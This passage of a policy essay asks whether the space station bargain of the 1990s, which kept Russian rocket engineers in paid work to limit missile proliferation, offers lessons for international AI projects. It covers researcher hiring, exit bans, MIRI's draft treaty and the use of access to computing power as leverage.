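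A Soyuz took three years to build, so in 2008 NASA had to order the craft it would need in 2012. In April it asked Congress for a longer exemption from the act, which by then also covered North Korea and Syria. In August, before Congress had granted it, Russia went to war with Georgia. *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (Behrens and Nikitin, 2008) reports that a House bill had combined the exemption with approval of a civil nuclear agreement with Russia, which Bush withdrew from Congress on 8 September. Congress put the exemption into a spending bill instead, and Bush signed it on 30 September, allowing the payments until July 2016.

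The administration could delay nuclear cooperation, but it needed Soyuz. American intelligence had reported that Russian organisations supplied missile goods and know-how to North Korea, China, Iran and India in 2006. Russia was becoming more helpful over Iran's nuclear programme, and required Iran to return the spent fuel from Bushehr. Station payments no longer depended on Russia's conduct, so they are unlikely to explain Russia's greater helpfulness over Iran.

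The Shuttle last flew in 2011, and for the next nine years NASA could get astronauts to the station only by buying seats on Soyuz. It was still buying them in 2020, so the exemption outlasted the 2016 deadline too. In 1993 the United States could have carried out a threat to stop working with Russia and still flown its own crews, but by 2011 it would have had to abandon the station to do so.

### The partnership after 2020

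In 2020 the American company SpaceX began flying astronauts to the station in its Crew Dragon spacecraft, so the United States no longer depended on Soyuz seats or needed to pay for them. Since 2022 the two countries have swapped seats without exchanging money, so that at least one American and one Russian are always aboard to run their linked halves of the station. The United States therefore no longer has seat payments to withhold from Russia.

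The commercial incentives of 1993 had also faded. American companies left their joint launch ventures with Russia around the mid-2000s, according to the Kennan Institute's *A U.S.-Russia Partnership in Space after the International Space Station*. The paper argues that Moscow still valued cooperation in space as a mark of great-power status. That could in principle give Washington some leverage, but the United States cannot end the cooperation without endangering its own station.

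Russia threatened to leave the station after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western governments imposed sanctions. The head of its space programme, Dmitry Rogozin, said it might stop working with the other partners. A year later Russia agreed to stay until at least 2028. NASA said at the time that no partner could run the station alone (Fortune, 2023). This mutual dependence has protected the station from quarrels between the American and Russian governments, including any over missiles.

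In July 2026 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, met NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, and committed Russia to the station until 2030. They also agreed to keep swapping seats and to coordinate satellites to avoid collisions, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). The terms Bakanov announced did not include missile exports. He later said Russia had extended the swaps at the Americans' request, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva's *В «Роскосмосе» сообщили о продлении перекрёстных полётов на МКС до 2030 года*. In November a NASA spokesman confirmed the extension, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026), which also cites Bakanov's estimate that the partners may sink the station in 2031 or 2032.

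The main dispute between NASA and Roscosmos is about air leaks in a tunnel in the station's Russian segment, which led five of the seven crew members to shelter in their Crew Dragon in June 2026. An editorial in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, *Peace in space, earthly problems* (2026), complained about the calm between Washington and Moscow, which "seem to be carrying on as if nothing were amiss".

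Russia has begun to import missiles from the countries it once supplied. American officials said in January 2024 that Russia was firing North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine. In September 2024 they said Iran had delivered short-range ballistic missiles to Russia, which Iran denied. Buying missiles does not break the MTCR's rules, but repaying North Korea with missile technology would. Western governments suspect Russia of doing so, despite its membership of the MTCR and its place on the station.

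In December 2025, during Vladimir Putin's visit to New Delhi, Bakanov said Roscosmos was discussing selling rocket engines to India and producing them there. The Moscow Times' *Roscosmos Exploring Rocket Engine Sales to India* reports that earlier talks concerned the RD-170 and RD-171, large engines of Soviet design. A deal combining engines and know-how would resemble the Glavkosmos contract that caused the 1993 dispute, but both countries now belong to the MTCR, which India joined in 2016. Roscosmos was reportedly discussing engine technology with China as well, which is a harder case because China has never joined. The United States has also relaxed its own approach. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* describes a 2025 policy change that set out when American officials may approve missile-technology exports they would normally refuse.

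### Gottemoeller's defence

Rose Gottemoeller, who handled Russia policy on Clinton's National Security Council staff, views the partnership more favourably. Space was part of her job in 1993, so she is assessing an initiative she helped to develop. In *Security Through Cooperation* (2026), she argues that successive presidents sincerely wanted to work with Russia, and she counts space among the fields in which the two countries made great progress.

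She uses "success" to mean cooperation that benefits both countries and makes their relations more stable. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), she recalled that the aim in 1993 was a smooth transition for Russia and stability afterwards. The station does well by this standard because Russians and Americans have lived on it together since November 2000, but the standard does not depend on whether missile exports fell. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Space, Nuclear Weapons, and U.S.-Russia Relations After the Cold War* (2026) summarises her case as nearly two decades of meaningful cooperation, which then broke down as Putin changed and Washington responded. For part of that time, American intelligence kept reporting Russian missile sales to Iran.

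Gottemoeller thinks Putin changed mainly because he feared political rivals at home and because of Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, in which Ukrainians rejected the presidential candidate he favoured. A share in a space station is unlikely to have outweighed either. She doubts that the United States can fully cooperate with Russia again while he is in power, though she thinks some business ties might resume sooner.

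## Whether joint AI projects could do the same for AI researchers

A joint AI project is a research or development programme on advanced AI that several states fund and staff together. Such projects have been proposed since at least 2023, and the early proposals had little to do with keeping researchers away from unwelcome employers. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to work on reducing the risks. They compared it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but warned that it might take safety researchers away from the companies at the forefront of AI, where they could be more useful. NASA did not have this worry in Russia, where a third of the space industry's workers had already left the industry. In *Computing Power and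 the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) listed a "joint AI megaproject" among the ways governments could use computing power to steer AI development.

The economist Stephen Roach makes the most direct comparison with the station in *From Russia With Love* (2026). He argues that the partnership lasted because neither side could run the station alone, and he wants the United States and China to share large projects in AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion on the same principle. He does not suggest hiring researchers to keep their skills from spreading. His proposal also conflicts with current policy, since the science agreement that the two governments extended in 2024 leaves out AI. Even some advocates of working with China would probably exclude AI. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) sorts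 research fields into green, yellow and red by risk. The red category comes largely from existing US lists of critical technologies, which include AI, and Wagner and Simon would keep red research classified or restricted to Americans.

The closest thing to the employment argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. They cite the ISTC as a precedent for offering incentives to AI experts who might lose their work under the treaty, and for keeping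 track of their jobs. In a companion post, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposed "funded placements" in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for rogue states to hire.

That is almost exactly the argument for keeping Russia's rocket engineers employed, but MIRI's model is a grant programme for individuals. None of these proposals would use a shared project like the space station to keep AI researchers from selling their skills.

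### How AI researchers differ from rocket engineers

Russia in the 1990s had far more rocket engineers than jobs for them, whereas AI companies compete for a small number of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 names on the contributor lists of six leading models, then added an allowance for companies that don't publish such lists. They think the people critical to the most advanced work probably number only in the hundreds. In 2025 the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model.

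Pay reflects this scarcity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025) calls that figure "somewhat unbelievable". Altman was describing a competitor's offers, which are poor evidence of ordinary salaries. Still, three such bonuses would exceed the total that the ISTC's funders had put into its projects by March 2001, before adjusting for inflation.

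It is less clear how far advanced AI depends on a few people's unwritten know-how. Companies trust only a small number of people to build a leading model, which suggests that experience matters a great deal. But others can also get much of what these people know without recruiting them, from papers, code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that secrets about algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect, and doubts that companies can defend their models against a determined government. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, whereas Iran still needed special steel and a wind tunnel after it received instructions for making the SS-4 missile.

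AI may also replace the people a jobs programme would employ. According to Scher, the leading companies were trying to automate their own researchers' work as of June 2026, but humans still played an important part in it. He gives no figure for AI's share of the work, but expects AI systems to do much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. A government with capable AI systems and enough chips would then have little need to hire researchers. Similarly, Allison and Herzog (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI may soon supply some of the expertise for which a government once needed skilled bomb designers.

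The two cases also differ in which employers governments worry about. In the 1990s Washington and Moscow agreed, at least officially, that Russian engineers should not build missiles for North Korea. With AI, the employers that most worry the United States and China are often in the other country. Frazier cites a finding that about a quarter of the 200 or so researchers behind the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent time at American academic institutions. He infers that the United States could have delayed the company by impeding those researchers' return to China, though he does not recommend it. By the same finding, about 150 of the researchers had not spent time there, so the delay might have been short. A joint project between the United States and China would bring together many of the people the two governments are trying to keep apart.

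China has already begun to restrict its researchers' travel:

- In March 2026 the authorities barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had bought for $2 billion, from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).
- By May, leading researchers at private companies were facing requests to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies.
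- On 15 September new rules came into force under which officials can stop people from leaving if they suspect them of illegal exports or technology deals that could put Chinese industry or technology at risk, as *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports.
- Later that month the Slovenian magazine Monitor, in *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, reported that the limits on leading AI experts now covered their spouses and children, and applied even to short private trips.

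An exit ban takes less money than the wages NASA paid, but it puts the burden on the researchers. It makes a standing policy of what the Russian police did at Sheremetyevo airport in 1992. A ban would make a joint project harder to staff, because Chinese participants would need permission to travel, and it does not stop anyone from sending code abroad. The United States would find it hard to impose one, since its constitution limits the government's power to interfere with people's movements.

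Finally, a partner's misconduct would be harder to detect. Iran had to test its missiles in the open, and its suppliers had to ship materials or send instructors. Scher cites an estimate that developers came up with about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

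### Hiring researchers in today's market

A joint AI project today would have to outbid some of the world's richest companies for people who already have jobs. NASA planned to spend $160 million a year in Russia, which could in principle have paid tens of thousands of people there. The same money would hire 160 AI researchers at a hypothetical $1 million a year each, which is modest compared with the reported bonuses.

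Those 160 would mostly come from companies that neither government objects to. The companies would then recruit and train replacements, so the number of people with the relevant skills might rise. Some researchers would accept lower pay to work on safety or in public service, but they are probably among the least likely to sell their skills to a dangerous government.

Governments also hire slowly. The US Tech Force, a federal scheme to recruit 1,000 technical experts a year, faces steep challenges, including slow security clearances and the need for agencies to find the money themselves, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. An international project would need approval from several governments.

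The station was meant to give Russian rocket engineers paid work so that they would not spread missile technology. That argument is weak for AI researchers, because private companies already meet most of their need for paid work. A joint project might still produce useful research, but that would be a different reason to fund it.

### Hiring researchers after a ban

MIRI's draft treaty would put AI researchers in a position closer to that of Russia's rocket engineers. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, but would no longer need many of the people who build new ones. MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

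Pay would presumably fall, and governments could afford to compete. Giving 5,000 people $500,000 a year each would cost $2.5 billion, a sixth of the $15 billion that Frazier reports for Meta's superintelligence team. The United States and China would also both want to keep researchers from working for any government or secret project that continued the banned research. The MIRI team worries that even a few researchers who moved to a country outside the treaty could give that country's programme a disproportionate boost.

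Oberg's objection, that foreign programmes need so few people that they can always find them, has less force when the skills are this rare. Suppose that only 300 people can lead the development of a more advanced model, and that a rogue programme needs 20 of them. To stop it from hiring 20, lawful employers would have to keep at least 281 of the 300, or nearly 94 per cent. That is still a demanding target, but officials could know all 300 by name and make each a suitable offer, which they could never have done with tens of thousands of rocket engineers.

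Placements would be only one of several influences on researchers. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If effort is proportional to headcount, 50 to 500 of 5,000 researchers would remain. They would be the ones most willing to break the law, out of conviction or for money, and a salary for safe research would probably appeal to them least.

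Many of the others would find work without help. The draft treaty encourages specialised AI for medicine, materials science and other fields, which would presumably need people with these skills. This work would also keep some of their dangerous skills fresh, much as civilian rocketry does for a missile engineer, so inspectors would have to watch people whose lawful research resembled the banned kind.

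The treaty would provide for some of this monitoring by letting inspectors interview researchers and track their employment status. Another version of the text, *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, adds their whereabouts. A joint laboratory might make it easier to keep track of researchers than separate national grants would. American and Chinese researchers who worked side by side would notice if a colleague stopped turning up, whereas GAO's auditors had no right to ask what ISTC scientists did with the rest of their time. Neither arrangement would help much once AI systems could do the research themselves, and inspectors would then have to look for chips.

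### Access in return for good conduct

The export-conditions argument requires a benefit that a partner values and the other members can take away. Computing power suits this purpose better than money or models. Sastry and colleagues note that people can be excluded from using chips because chips are physical objects, whereas algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Once a partner has copied a model, nobody can reliably take it back. To keep its leverage, a joint project would therefore let members use its models on machines it controlled, without giving them the weights.

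Other arms-control bodies already reward membership. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons both help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. Ho and colleagues suggested, more tentatively, that developing advanced AI together or sharing access to it could persuade states to accept common rules. Under MIRI's more specific proposals, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and non-members could not buy AI chips. The draft treaty also allows for devices that would remotely disable a member's chips if inspectors could not confirm that the member was obeying the rules. The United States had no comparable hold over Russia by 2011, when NASA depended on Soyuz for every seat to the station.

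These terms would probably attract small countries more than China, which has its own AI companies and is trying to build its own chip industry. The MIRI team thinks China's progress on chips is slow. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) think the American and allied lead is temporary, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China. A threat to withdraw computing power would be less effective as China needed it less. But if the reports about passports are right, Beijing controls its AI companies more firmly than Moscow controlled Glavkosmos in 1993, so a promise from the Chinese government might be more reliable.

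Roach's advice would weaken the threat further. He wants the partners to depend on each other so heavily that leaving would badly hurt either one, but that kind of dependence stopped Washington from using the station to influence Russian missile exports. It is hard to see how governments could design a project both to survive quarrels and to punish misconduct.

A joint project could also spread the capabilities it was supposed to contain. Researchers from every member state would learn its methods and could take them home. American officials had much the same fear about the training in the Glavkosmos contract. Even cooperation on safety carries some of this risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and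 a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

The usual reply is that a project can confine itself to safety research, as Ho and colleagues proposed. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, since researchers need access to advanced models to test them. Companies may be reluctant to grant that access to a laboratory with foreign staff. The restriction would also weaken both nonproliferation arguments. A safety project would mainly hire safety specialists and might miss the people best able to build dangerous systems, just as the station's money went to companies with few missile specialists. A government that cared mostly about building more powerful AI would also lose little if the other members expelled it.

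### Whether nonproliferation suits AI at all

Horowitz and Kahn object to any AI policy modelled on nuclear nonproliferation. They argue that AI is useful throughout the economy, while the most important strategic use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI also has no ingredient like enriched uranium that a group of suppliers can withhold, and its value rises gradually with its performance, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not. Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on standards and on bodies like those that oversee civil aviation and telecommunications.

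These objections apply less to the 1993 bargain than to nuclear safeguards. Rockets have large civilian uses, and the MTCR restricts knowledge as well as hardware. Missiles also improve gradually, so delaying a programme can be worthwhile even if nobody can stop it. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can cause useful delays and that superintelligence might give its owner a lasting advantage, though they consider the latter idea unproven. But the comparison with missiles is not very encouraging, because Russian know-how reached Iran despite the MTCR and the station.

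Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, argues that such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly, because it helps to learn which policies would fail for AI. One failure she discusses is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could raise the same objection to a joint AI project if the United States and its allies controlled the chips.
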